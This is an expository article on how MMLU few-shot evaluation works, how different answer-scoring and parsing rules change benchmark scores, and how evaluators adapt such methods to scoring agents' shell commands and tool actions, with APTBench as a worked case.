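# MMLU-style few-shot evaluation and its adaptation to generated actions

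## The MMLU few-shot protocol

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a test of language models with four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test and a procedure for running it. The evaluator shows a model a few solved questions, adds a new one, and checks which answer letter the model assigns the highest probability. Mai and Liang reran the test at Stanford with one standard set of prompts, and observed in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that nearly every language model developer had come to publish an MMLU score.

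Many newer tests evaluate models that act by running shell commands, calling software tools or clicking through web pages. These models have no list of options to pick from, so most parts of the MMLU procedure need to be replaced.

### Tokens, base models and few-shot prompts

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer one, a punctuation mark or a single letter. The text that goes into the model is the prompt. Given a prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks one token by some rule, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. The rule matters a good deal for agents but has no effect on the original MMLU protocol, which generates no text.

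Developers build a language model in two stages. Pretraining adjusts the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, hold conversations or use tools.

A base model given only an exam question may continue with another exam question, because pages of exam questions look like that. Telling it to answer may not help, since it hasn't been trained to follow instructions. Few-shot prompting works around this by putting a few solved items in the prompt before the item under test, so that the most natural continuation is a solution in the same style. Each solved item is called an in-context example, or "shot", so a five-shot prompt has five and a zero-shot prompt has none. The model's parameters don't change.

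### The questions

Students collected the MMLU questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the US Medical Licensing Examination and the Graduate Record Examination. Hendrycks and colleagues report 15,908 questions in three parts. The development set has five questions per subject, 285 in all, which serve as in-context examples. The validation set has 1,540 questions for tuning settings, and the test set has 14,079, with at least 100 per subject. These add up to 15,904, so the paper's counts contain a small error. Later studies, such as *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu and colleagues, 2023), count 14,042 test questions. The difference of 37 questions hardly affects scores, since one percentage point is about 140 questions.

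MMLU uses multiple-choice questions because they are easy to score by counting correct letters. Some researchers at the time wanted to judge models on the text they wrote, but Hendrycks and colleagues replied that generated language is "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and has no standard metric.

### Running one question

For each test question, the evaluator does the following.

1. Start the prompt with a subject line: "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about [subject]."
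2. Add up to five solved questions from that subject's development set, each with its four options and the correct letter.
3. Add the test question and its options in the same layout.
4. End the prompt with "Answer:" and no letter.
5. Run the model once and read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token.
6. Take the most probable of the four as the model's answer and compare it with the key.

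Here is a two-shot prompt in that format, with made-up questions:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about astronomy.

Which planet orbits closest to the Sun?
(A) Venus (B) Mercury (C) Mars (D) Earth
Answer: B

Which force keeps the Moon in orbit around the Earth?
(A) Friction (B) Magnetism (C) Gravity (D) Air pressure
Answer: C

Which of these objects is a star?
(A) Sirius (B) Titan (C) Ceres (D) Europa
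Answer:
```

The procedure in steps 5 and 6 is letter scoring. In symbols, the recorded answer is

$$\hat{\ell} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A, B, C, D\}} P(\ell \mid \text{prompt}).$$

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.20 to "A", 0.03 to "B", 0.02 to "C", 0.05 to "D" and 0.55 to the first token of "Sirius". If it were generating text freely, it would probably write the star's name. Letter scoring compares only the four letter tokens, so it records A, which is correct. It can never return an unreadable answer because it always picks one of those four letters.

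The score is accuracy, the share of test questions on which the recorded letter matches the answer key. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated overall accuracy by pooling the questions from all subjects, so a subject with many questions counts for more than one with 100.

Letter scoring also gives a confidence figure with no extra step. GPT-3, the OpenAI base model that the 2020 paper focused on, put 97.5% on "23" when asked how many chromosomes human somatic cells have. The correct answer is 46, in 23 pairs. GPT-3's average confidence in a subject differed from its accuracy in that subject by up to 24 percentage points without examples and up to 14 with them.

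### What the five examples do

The model has to learn the subject in pretraining, not from the few-shot examples. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that fewer than 5,000 multistate bar exam questions exist, far too few to learn law from. When they trained RoBERTa, a much smaller model, on about 2,000 extra law questions, it reached 32.8% on the professional law subject. Further pretraining on 1.6 million legal case summaries raised that to 36.1%. Since thousands of questions helped RoBERTa so little, five examples probably don't teach a model much law.

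The examples can convey the task (pick the correct option) and the answer format (one capital letter after "Answer:"). GPT-3 scored 37.7% zero-shot and 43.9% few-shot, and accuracy rose with each increase in the number of examples. Letter scoring does not allow malformed answers, so the examples must have raised accuracy by shifting probability among the four letters. One plausible reason is that "A" is also an English word. After a bare "Answer:", some of its probability may come from sentences that begin with "A", and a few solved questions make clear that the letter is a label.

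Format matters much more when the model writes its answer. Akter and colleagues scored only the first character of the output, so a correct answer later in the text counted as wrong. Mai and Liang also had models write the letter, because many commercial interfaces no longer reveal token probabilities. They found that Anthropic's post-trained Claude 3 models replied in full sentences despite five examples that each ended in a single letter. The models complied once the prompt included an instruction to answer with only a letter.

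The same five examples that steer a base model can fail on a post-trained model, which does better with a plain instruction. OpenAI's public evaluation library, *simple-evals*, omits the examples and describes few-shot prompts as "carryovers from evaluating base models".

### Scores in 2020 and now

In 2020, three smaller versions of GPT-3, with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, scored about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from random guessing. The version with 175 billion parameters scored 43.9%, with accuracy by subject ranging from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. Unspecialised crowd workers scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real exam takers where they could find it and an "educated guess" where they could not.

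UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets, scored higher than GPT-3 in the paper, with 48.9%. It wrote out an answer, and the evaluators assigned it to the option with the greatest token overlap, so the first table of MMLU results mixed two scoring rules.

Scores then climbed quickly, from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, which is above the expert estimate (*From BERT to Frontier Agents*, 2026). The highest MMLU score in simple-evals is 93.3%, for OpenAI's o3 at its high reasoning setting. OpenAI stopped adding new models to that library in July 2025, and other leading developers have also dropped the test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) found no reported MMLU score for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8-Max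 as of August 2026. The closest recent figure is Claude Fable 5.1's average of 94.0% on Global MMLU, which extends the test to 42 languages (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

The best MMLU scores may not rise much further. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits a logistic curve to the best score at each date, and the curve levels off at 94%.

None of the recent figures comes from the 2020 protocol. OpenAI's library uses zero-shot prompts and has the model write out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic also ran Fable 5.1 with reasoning on. Reasoning can raise a score by several points. Google reported 90.04% for Gemini Ultra with an elaborate reasoning procedure and 83.7% with ordinary five-shot prompts, which Mai and Liang cite as an example of inconsistent reporting. The rise in scores since 2020 therefore reflects both better models and changed methods, although the changed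 methods alone don't explain a gain of fifty points.

A score above 90% on MMLU no longer distinguishes the strongest models either. Agarwal and Jain list Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, at 90.6%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, the same model scored 11.2% with tools, against 64.7% for Claude Opus 5. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor from 2024 with ten options per question, is also becoming saturated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the top fifteen models all scored above 87% on it by early 2026.

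High scores could also come from memorisation. Hendrycks and colleagues checked this for GPT-3. If it had memorised the questions, it should have done best on the subjects whose question text it rated most probable. The correlation was instead negative (r = −0.56 in the few-shot setting), and they concluded that GPT-3 had not memorised the exact questions. This is reasonable evidence about GPT-3, but it is no evidence about models trained after the whole test, including the answers, went online.

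### Five conditions that generated actions remove

MMLU is mostly no longer useful for ranking leading models, but evaluators still use its solved examples, fixed prompt, and single accuracy figure when they test something new. These elements work together under five conditions, all of which generated actions remove: a closed set of options, a one-token answer, a known chance level, no sampling, and the same examples for every model.

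An action is model output that a program executes, such as a shell command, a tool call or a click. For comparison, the Toolathlon test in Anthropic's system card has 108 tasks and more than 600 tools across 32 applications. Programs check what the model's actions changed.

Each MMLU question comes with four answer options, exactly one of which counts as correct. When a model generates shell commands instead, nobody can list every command that would solve a task, and usually several would. For example, `rm notes.txt` and `unlink notes.txt` delete the same file. An evaluator who accepts only one reference text will mark good actions wrong. To accept every correct command, the evaluator has to execute the model's command and check the result, which is roughly what Toolathlon's checkers do.

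Even a short command takes several tokens, and one wrong token in a file name makes the command wrong. A whole task takes many actions. Fable 5.1 averaged 23.7 turns per Toolathlon trajectory, which is the full sequence of the model's thoughts, its actions and the environment's responses. The evaluator therefore can't score the output by reading four probabilities at a single position in the text, as it can for MMLU. A parser, the program that extracts an action from generated text, has to find the command first, and it can fail on output that a person would understand immediately.

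Guessing at random among MMLU's four options earns 25% on average. If a model answers a fraction $k$ of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses evenly on the rest, its expected accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$. GPT-3's few-shot accuracy of 43.9% then corresponds to $k \approx 0.25$, and its zero-shot accuracy of 37.7% to $k \approx 0.17$. This estimate is crude, because a model can also rule out one or two options and guess among the others, but it shows how much of an early MMLU score could come from guessing.

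Random guessing scores about 25% on MMLU but near zero on an action test, because random text almost never completes a task. Akter and colleagues found that the open model Mixtral scored 68.81% on five-shot MMLU and 1.39% on WebArena, where a model has to carry out instructions on websites. Low scores are also harder to interpret on an action test, since a model at 1% may lack the skill, or may have it but write its commands in a syntax that the parser rejects.

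A model generates an action token by token, so the evaluator has to choose a rule for picking tokens, and repeated runs can give different results. Letter scoring involves no sampling, so a second run on the same prompt gives the evaluator the same four numbers, apart from small computational differences. Fable 5.1 completed 81.5% of the 108 Toolathlon tasks at least once in three attempts and 73.1% in all three, which means it had mixed results on nine tasks.

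Even on MMLU, models did not always receive the same prompt. Mai and Liang used the same five examples per subject for all models, but they had to rearrange the prompt for Claude 2 because Anthropic's interface rejected the standard layout. Examples of actions must also match the scaffold, the software that prompts the model, executes its actions and returns the results. An example solved with shell commands gives little guidance to a model that has to click. Two models that start with identical examples will still have different prompts after a few steps, because each new prompt contains the results of the model's own earlier actions.

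## Scoring letters, option texts and written answers

Letter scoring is one of at least five methods evaluators have used to read a language model's multiple-choice answers on MMLU. The choice of method can change a model's score by about fifteen points, and in 2023 it reversed the order of two well-known models.

An evaluator can read the probabilities that the model assigns to fixed texts, such as a letter or a whole option, or let the model write and then look for an answer in the output. Tests of actions depend on the second method, so the errors that come with written answers also affect tests of agents.

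### The scoring rules

Letter scoring compares only the four letters. First-token scoring drops that restriction. Given a prompt $q$ that ends in "Answer:", the model writes its most probable next token out of its whole vocabulary $V$,

$$\hat{v} = \arg\max_{v \in V} P(v \mid q),$$

and gets credit only if that token is the correct letter.

Option-text scoring ignores the letters. The evaluator usually leaves the list of options out of the prompt, places each option's text after "Answer:" in turn, and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. For option $i$ with tokens $t_{i,1}, \dots, t_{i,n_i}$, the score is

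$$S_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \log P(t_{i,j} \mid q, t_{i,1}, \dots, t_{i,j-1}),$$

and the option with the highest $S_i$ wins. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so extra tokens almost always lower the sum and long options tend to lose.

The usual fix is to divide the sum by length. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes the common variants in *multiple choice normalization*. For GPT-3, OpenAI used the average per token, $S_i / n_i$, on most tasks. That average depends on how a model's tokenizer splits the text, so two models that assign the same probability to every text can still get different scores. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source library for running tests, divides by the number of bytes instead. It reports accuracy under the plain sum as `acc` and under the byte-normalised sum as `acc_norm`.

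On a few datasets OpenAI instead used $S_i - \log P(\text{option } i)$, which measures how much the question raises the probability of the option's text. This takes an extra run of the model. EleutherAI says OpenAI's only stated reason for using it on those datasets was that it gave better results.

Dividing by length can also overcorrect, and Oostermeijer (2026) found in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* that it often produces a bias towards long options. Oostermeijer's alternative, Bayesian accuracy, computes the probability of each option given an explicit assumption about how long answers tend to be. It needs no extra model runs and showed less length bias than either the plain or the normalised sum.

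Generative scoring lets the model write a text $g$, often with reasoning before the answer. A parser $\phi$ then turns the text into an answer:

$$\hat{a} = \phi(g), \qquad \phi(g) \in \{A, B, C, D, \bot\}.$$

The symbol $\bot$ means that the parser found no answer.

### One question under every rule

Here is a made-up question with made-up numbers: "What causes the phases of the Moon?" The correct option is C.

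| Option | Letter probability | Tokens | Summed log-probability | Per token | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Its rotation | 0.05 | 2 | −4.0 | −2.00 | −0.33 |
| B. The shadow that the Earth casts | 0.21 | 6 | −7.8 | −1.30 | −0.25 |
| C. The changing angle between the Sun, Earth and Moon | 0.18 | 10 | −11.0 | −1.10 | −0.22 |
| D. Passing clouds | 0.02 | 2 | −10.0 | −5.00 | −0.71 |

Letter scoring records B, which is wrong.

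Suppose the most probable next token in the whole vocabulary is "The", at 0.31. First-token scoring then gives the model no credit, because "The" isn't an answer letter. Options B and C both begin with "The", so even a lenient grader couldn't tell which one the model was about to write.

Option A has the highest summed log-probability. The text "Its rotation" is about 1,100 times as probable as the text of option C ($e^{-4}$ against $e^{-11}$), and much of that gap exists because option A is eight tokens shorter.

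Dividing by tokens or by characters picks C, but the per-token result depends on the tokenizer. If another model gave every option the same total as before but its tokenizer split option C into eight tokens instead of ten, C would average −1.38 and fall below B's −1.30. The per-character figures would stay the same.

With generative scoring, the model might write that the Earth's shadow causes eclipses, that phases depend on where the Moon is relative to the Sun, and end with "The answer is (C)". The parser returns C. If the model instead ended with "so it must be the changing angle", a parser that looks for a letter would return nothing. The model's recorded answer to this question is therefore A, B, C or nothing, depending on the scoring rule.

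### The 2023 leaderboard discrepancy

In 2023 users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to the evaluation code. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness, while Meta had adapted the code that Hendrycks and colleagues released with the test. The Hugging Face team found a third implementation in HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework, and ran eight models through all three.

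The original code used letter scoring. HELM had the model generate its answer and compared the output with the correct letter, which amounts to first-token scoring. The harness listed the options in the prompt and scored each one by summing the log-probabilities of its letter and text, for example "C. The second pharyngeal arch". The prompts also differed slightly. HELM and the harness put "Question:" before the question, and the harness also put "Choices:" before the options and left out the opening line that names the subject.

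| Model | HELM | Harness (January 2023) | Original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.637 | 0.488 | 0.636 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.583 | 0.457 | 0.584 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.571 | 0.527 | 0.558 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.471 | 0.377 | 0.470 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.339 | 0.342 | 0.351 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.278 | 0.350 | 0.254 |
| RedPajama-7B | 0.275 | 0.340 | 0.269 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.256 | 0.333 | 0.262 |

LLaMA-65B scored 6.6 points higher than Falcon-40B in HELM and 7.8 points higher with the original code, but 3.9 points lower in the harness.

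HELM's scores are within 2.4 points of the original code's on every model. On an identical prompt, first-token scoring can't give a higher score than letter scoring, because a correct letter that is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary is also the most probable of the four letters. But HELM scored Falcon-40B 1.3 points higher than the original code did, so that difference must come from the prompts.

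The harness's rule raised the weakest models by seven to ten points and lowered the strongest by up to fifteen, which shrank the gap between the best and the worst model from 38 points to 19. Wei, Chen and Luo (2024), in *Rethinking Generative Large Language Model Evaluation for Semantic Comprehension*, found a similar pattern when they ran 24 models zero-shot on eleven multiple-choice datasets, including MMLU. The smallest LLaMA (7B) averaged 40.4% with letter scoring and 52.8% with summed option texts, while LLaMA-65B averaged 67.5% and 58.3%. A likely reason is that letter scoring requires the model to connect a letter to a text earlier in the prompt, and a small base model may assign the right text a high probability and still fail at that step. Option-text scoring removes the step, but a strong model can then no longer compare the options with each other.

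Wei and colleagues also rotated the order of the options and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every order. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to 58.4% for LLaMA-2 70B and from 36.0% to 2.2% for MPT-7B, a small base model. MPT-7B's scores are fairly close to those of a model that always picks the same letter, which would get about a quarter of four-option questions right on the ordinary test and none on the rotated one.

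The harness's choice to rank each letter together with its text seems to have been a poor one in its own right. In *MMLU evaluation setting*, jordane95 asked a Hugging Face dataset team about this method, and the team replied that it generally did worse than scoring either the letters or the option texts alone.

EleutherAI's contributors rewrote the harness's MMLU task to follow the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the whole leaderboard with the new version. But the Hugging Face team didn't think letter scoring was clearly the best rule. They pointed out that it limits the model to four answers, which may help weak models too much, and that companies don't always give access to their models' probabilities.

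### Letting the model write

Mai and Liang had models write the letter for that last reason. They ran the whole test split in all 57 subjects, whereas two earlier HELM leaderboards had covered only five, and compared the scores of 25 models with the figures that developers had published. HELM's scores were lower for all eight proprietary models, by 1.4 to 5.0 points. For 16 of the 17 open models, the difference was between −0.2 and +1.8 points, and for Mistral 7B it was −3.5. Mai and Liang point out that many developers don't publish enough about their prompts, and that the GPT-4 and PaLM 2 figures came from internal versions that outsiders can't test. They also had to alter the prompt for Claude, so developers aren't responsible for every gap.

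A one-letter answer gives the model no room to reason. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) prompts the model to reason first by showing it five worked examples from the same discipline. Each example includes written reasoning and ends with "the answer is (X)". *MMLU-Pro* took the reasoning from Chain-of-Thought Hub, an earlier collection based on MMLU questions, and extended the lists of options. To score an output, a program searches for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J. If that fails, it searches for "Answer:" followed by a letter.

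Some developers needed more than two patterns. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small models from Liquid AI, describes an MMLU-Pro parser that tries six kinds of pattern in a fixed order. It looks first for a letter such as "A." or "A)" at the start of any of the last five lines, and only then for "answer is (X)". If a model wrote "The answer is (C)" and added a closing line beginning "A) is wrong because", this parser would probably return A. Liquid AI also had to exclude the phrase "A: Let's think step by step", where "A" means "answer".

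Some evaluators ask for the text of the option instead of the letter. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary language models with a design that generates text in blocks. That design's estimated probabilities were a poor guide to the quality of its output, so the paper scored every model on the text it generated. The MMLU prompt has two examples, each ending in the full text of the correct option. A program cuts the output at the first line break and compares it with the options.

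Guo and colleagues describe that comparison in two ways. In the appendix, the program assigns each output to the best-matching option, much as Hendrycks and colleagues did for UnifiedQA, but in the main text it requires a strict string match. The scores fit the strict version better, because several of their models scored between 5% and 8% on MMLU. If the program had assigned every output to one of the four options, even nonsense should have scored about 25%.

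How an evaluation scores missing answers matters most when the token limit is low. Li (2026) counted unparseable MMLU-Pro answers as wrong in *DRVEXO-4B-Unified*. The four-billion-parameter model scored 59.13% on all 12,032 questions with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and a limit of 2,048 new tokens. It scored 77.93% on 3,000 of those questions with sampling, a long thinking phase and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

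Li changed the prompt, the decoding, the token limit and the question set together, so the 19-point gap doesn't measure the effect of any one of them. But tight limits often cut answers off. On MMMU, a test with images, 223 of 900 answers hit the limit in Li's restricted setup, compared with two in the generous one.

### When the parser fails

A parser that misses correct answers lowers a model's score, just as the model's not knowing them would. Dwivedi and Soni (2026) report a case in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* where parser misses lowered scores by a large amount. They asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four categories (world, sports, business, and science and technology), varying the number of examples in the prompt. They measured macro-averaged F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and averages the four results. A perfect score is 1.

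With five examples in the prompt, the original parser could not read 76% of the answers from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and the model's F1 was 0.256. A corrected parser failed on 2% of the answers, and the F1 rose to 0.785. The correction moved the model from a distant last among the five models to fourth.

Dwivedi and Soni write that the parser deflated the model's F1 by up to 206%. They never define this figure, and a score that can't go below zero can't fall by more than 100%. The number matches the rise from the faulty score to the corrected one:

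$$\frac{0.7850 - 0.2563}{0.2563} \approx 2.06.$$

Expressed as a fall from the corrected score, the loss is 67%.

The study's account of the fault also has problems. The printed code for the faulty parser looks for each category name anywhere in the output and ignores case, so it would have found "World" in the study's example of a typical failure. That example has twenty words plus punctuation, which is also too long for the study's 20-token output limit. The error described fits a stricter parser that accepts only an output identical to a category name, so the printed code probably did not produce the scores. The study is decent evidence that a parser can ruin a result, but weak evidence about how often this happens or why.

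The harness has had similar problems. A change listed in EleutherAI's *Releases* raised the score of Orca 2, a Microsoft model, from 0% to 42% on a zero-shot version of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Contributors had changed both the parsing and the prompts, so the parser may not account for the whole difference. A parser that misses one answer in ten would be harder to notice than one that produces a score of 0%, because its scores would look normal.

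Answers are harder to parse when models reason at length, because the reasoning may mention several options before it settles on one. Since July 2025 the harness has had a setting that strips the reasoning before scoring, according to its PyPI page, *Language Model Evaluation Harness*. The extraction rule still affects scores after that. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) compares several rules on MMLU-Pro. The harness's own rule gave higher scores than rules tuned to the original four-option MMLU. Answer Regeneration, which runs the model again to get a clean final answer from its own reasoning, gave higher scores still and came closer to the published figures, without being tuned to a particular test.

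A lenient parser can raise scores by crediting answers that the model never gave, so a higher score doesn't prove that an extraction rule is better. Agreement with published figures is only partial support, because those figures come from other parsers and prompts. Reading a sample of raw outputs by hand is a more direct check. Dwivedi and Soni recommend keeping such a sample and reporting the share of unparseable answers next to every score.

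Leaving unparseable answers out of the count can inflate a model's score. If the model tends to ramble on hard questions, dropping those answers leaves mostly easy ones. Counting them as wrong can distort other measurements. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) examines how well the length of an answer predicts that it is wrong. If the grader often can't match long answers to an option, some of the apparent link between length and error comes from the grader. The paper reports that this inflated the apparent link for Google's Gemma models.

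### MMLU without the options

Under all of these rules the options help the model, because they either appear in the prompt or limit which answers count. An evaluator who removes the options has to drop the questions that make no sense without them, and needs a judge that can recognise a correct answer in different words.

Wei and colleagues removed MMLU questions that contain phrases such as "which of the following", have a blank to fill in, or include options such as "none" or "both", leaving 7,223 questions. They gave these to LLaMA-2-Chat-13B without the options, and GPT-4 picked the option closest in meaning to each response. LLaMA-2-Chat-13B scored 39.7% this way and 54.0% with letter scoring. The 14-point gap is approximate because GPT-4 agreed with human graders only 80% of the time on a sample of 500 questions from six datasets.

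Listing the answer options doesn't always help a model. When asked to divide 1,224 by 9, LLaMA-2-Chat-13B chose 135 from the options but wrote the correct answer, 136, without them. On a question about where planned communities are usually found in the United States, Alpaca-13B picked the right letter but repeated the question when it had no options.

Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen (2024) ran a larger comparison in *Open-LLM-Leaderboard*. They had GPT-4 label whether each question could be answered without its options. About 40 of 100 rejected questions they checked were answerable, so they added a second pass in which GPT-4 rated the rejected questions from 1 to 10, and they kept the higher-rated ones. This left 7,784 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions. GPT-4 also graded the written answers against the correct option, with an error rate below 5% on 100 responses.

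Myrzakhan and colleagues attribute the drop in scores largely to lucky guesses in the multiple-choice version. To check this, we can set the formula $k + (1-k)/4$ from the discussion of random guessing equal to a model's multiple-choice score. Solving for $k$ then gives the score the model would get if it lost only its lucky guesses.

| Model | With options (%) | With options, lucky guesses removed (%) | Without options (%) |
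|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.3 | 83.0 | 74.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83.5 | 78.0 | 70.2 |
| Mistral Large | 79.5 | 72.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.3 | 61.7 | 65.4 |
| Gemini Pro | 65.7 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Lucky guesses can explain the whole drop for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. They can also explain it for LLaMA-2-Chat-13B in the test by Wei and colleagues, where the formula gives 38.7% and the model scored 39.7%. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus lost about eight points more than guessing can explain. Both models may be better at recognising a correct answer than at producing one, or the judge may have rejected some good answers that differed from the reference. The five models rank in the same order on MMLU with and without options.

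Across nine datasets the average drop was about 25 points, much more than on MMLU. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, accounts for a good part of this drop. GPT-4 scored 91.0% on it with options and 24.4% without them. Most scenes have many sensible continuations, but the judge had only one to compare against, so Myrzakhan and colleagues left HellaSwag out of their final ranking.

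## Turning an action into something that can be scored

Evaluators score actions in four main ways, which differ in how they treat the many commands that could do the same job.

| Method | What the model gets | What counts as correct | Chance level | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The situation and a list of candidate actions | The right candidate gets the highest probability | One divided by the number of candidates | A "wrong" candidate would also work, or the list gives the answer away |
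| Exact match | The situation | The model's text equals the reference text | Near zero | A working action in other words gets no credit |
| Word overlap | The situation | Partial credit for words shared with the reference | Well above zero if most actions share stock words | A broken action earns more than a working one |
| Execution | The situation and a live environment | The environment ends up in the required state | Near zero | The check looks at too little, or accepts only one of several good results |

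### One command under every method

In one example from *APTBench*, a test of base models (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025), the prompt contains a plan for installing a research repository and the six commands run so far, which create and activate a Python environment and install four packages. The reference answer for the next command is `pip install requests`.

The command `python -m pip install requests` has the same effect, since it starts the same installer through Python. The table below scores both commands and two others. Word overlap here is the F1 score for single words, splitting at spaces:

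$$\text{F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in output} + \text{words in reference}}.$$

For execution, suppose the evaluator runs the command and then checks whether Python can import the `requests` package.

| Model's output | Exact match | Word overlap | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pip install requests` | 1 | 1.00 | pass |
| `python -m pip install requests` | 0 | 0.75 | pass |
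| `pip install --dry-run requests` | 0 | 0.86 | fail |
| `pip install numpy` | 0 | 0.67 | fail |

Exact match marks the second command wrong, although the command works. Word overlap gives it partial credit, but gives more to the dry run, which only prints what pip would install. Even the command that installs the wrong package scores 0.67, because two of its three words match.

Executing the commands classifies the first three correctly, but the result depends on the starting state. If an earlier command had already installed `requests` as a dependency of another package, an empty command would also pass.

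The last row is harder to judge. The plan includes installing the required dependencies but doesn't name them, so a model has no good way to predict that `requests` comes next. Installing `numpy` first might be sensible. An evaluator who wants to accept any reasonable order has to let the model finish the installation and then check whether the repository runs.

To score the same step by ranking, the evaluator could offer four candidates:

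- A. `pip install requests`
- B. `pip install --dry-run requests`
- C. `pip install -e ./src/clip/`
- D. `conda deactivate`

The evaluator can compare the probabilities of the letters or of the whole commands, as with MMLU. A model that doesn't know which package is missing can still pick A by elimination, because B installs nothing, C repeats an earlier command and D leaves the environment. If the evaluator had listed `python -m pip install requests` as a wrong option, a second right answer would count as an error.

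Ranking is the oldest of these approaches for language models that act. SayCan, a 2022 Google robotics system, had a fixed list of skills, such as picking up an object. A language model rated how well the text of each skill fitted the instruction, and a second model estimated whether the robot could carry out the skill from where it stood. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, count SayCan among the early steps towards general agents. Mind2Web, a 2023 dataset of recorded web tasks, had models pick the page element to click from multiple-choice lists and compared their choices with a person's clicks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, object that such comparisons ignore other ways of reaching the same goal.

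### How APTBench makes its questions

Qin and colleagues wanted to measure agent ability during pretraining, when developers can still change the training data. Base models can't reliably complete long tasks, so APTBench splits successful trajectories into single questions. It has 3,727 questions on software engineering and 2,255 on "deep research", in which an agent searches the web and writes an answer or a report.

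The basic method is to take a trajectory that solved its task, cut it after some step $T$, and show the model everything before the cut. Step $T+1$ then serves as the correct answer.

Plans became multiple-choice questions because several plans can be reasonable at the same point. With a list of options, the evaluator only has to make sure that one is the best. Reports became multiple-choice questions too, since base models struggle to write long ones. Commands are short, so the model writes them out and the evaluator requires an exact match. Qin and colleagues justify this by noting that a tool call needs the right tool name and precise arguments. That supports checking the arguments strictly, but an exact match also rejects commands with the right arguments, such as `python -m pip install requests` when the reference answer is `pip install requests`.

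They also dropped setup commands longer than 20 tokens, because base models produce unstable output. Dropping them probably makes the command questions easier than real installation work.

Some trajectories come from written instructions rather than recorded runs. For the installation questions, Qin and colleagues treated the README files of 489 repositories from recent machine-learning conferences as the path a person would follow. A language model extracted the plan and commands from each file. People checked the finished questions, but the paper doesn't describe anyone running the commands.

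Most of the wrong options are damaged copies of the right one:

- **Installation plans.** A language model, prompted to act as a "Chaos Engineer", moves a step ahead of one it depends on, drops an essential step or adds a harmful one.
- **Next research step.** A language model writes five bad alternatives, such as repeating a search, opening an irrelevant page, stopping too early, or pairing the right subtask with a malformed tool call. The prompt tells it to avoid alternatives that would also be correct, such as the same search in different words.
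- **Report outlines.** A program swaps, moves, deletes or adds sections by fixed rules, which gives six wrong outlines.
- **Finished reports.** A language model makes figures vague, reverses cause and effect, adds typing errors or leaves out points the user wanted. It keeps the length the same so that length doesn't reveal the answer.

For bug-fixing plans, the wrong options are later steps from the same trajectory. This is risky because a later step may also be a good next step. In one published example, the correct plan is to rerun the script that reproduces the bug. One of the "wrong" plans is to check whether the changes affect other tests, which many programmers would be happy to do first.

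The research questions with short answers use both exact match and ROUGE-1, a standard measure of word overlap. One question asks which agrarian university the winner of Abkhazia's 2025 presidential election attended, and the reference answer is "Saratov State Agrarian University". A web page in the trajectory calls it "N.I. Saratov State Vavilov Agrarian University". A model that copied this name would fail exact match and get an overlap F1 of 0.80. "Abkhazian State University", which other pages in the trajectory mention, is wrong but would get 0.57. On the English questions, GLM-4.5, a large Chinese model, scored 44.8% on exact match and 65.0% on ROUGE-1. The exact-match score is a lower bound on its share of correct answers, but the ROUGE-1 score doesn't measure that share because wrong answers can get partial credit.

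### Testing the APTBench scores

Qin and colleagues used greedy decoding to run 14 base models, ranging from 1.7 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B) to a trillion (Kimi K2). This table gives the lowest and highest score on each task. The item counts for research tasks cover English and Chinese, but the scores are for English only.

| Task | Format | Items | Chance (%) | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
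| Installation: choose the plan | Choice | 437 | Not stated | 14.2 | 90.2 |
| Installation: write the next command | Exact match | 1,084 | Near 0 | 9.5 | 43.2 |
| Installation: choose the remedy for an error | Choice | 147 | Not stated | 17.0 | 85.7 |
| Bug fixing: choose the next plan | Choice | 243 | Not stated | 27.2 | 60.9 |
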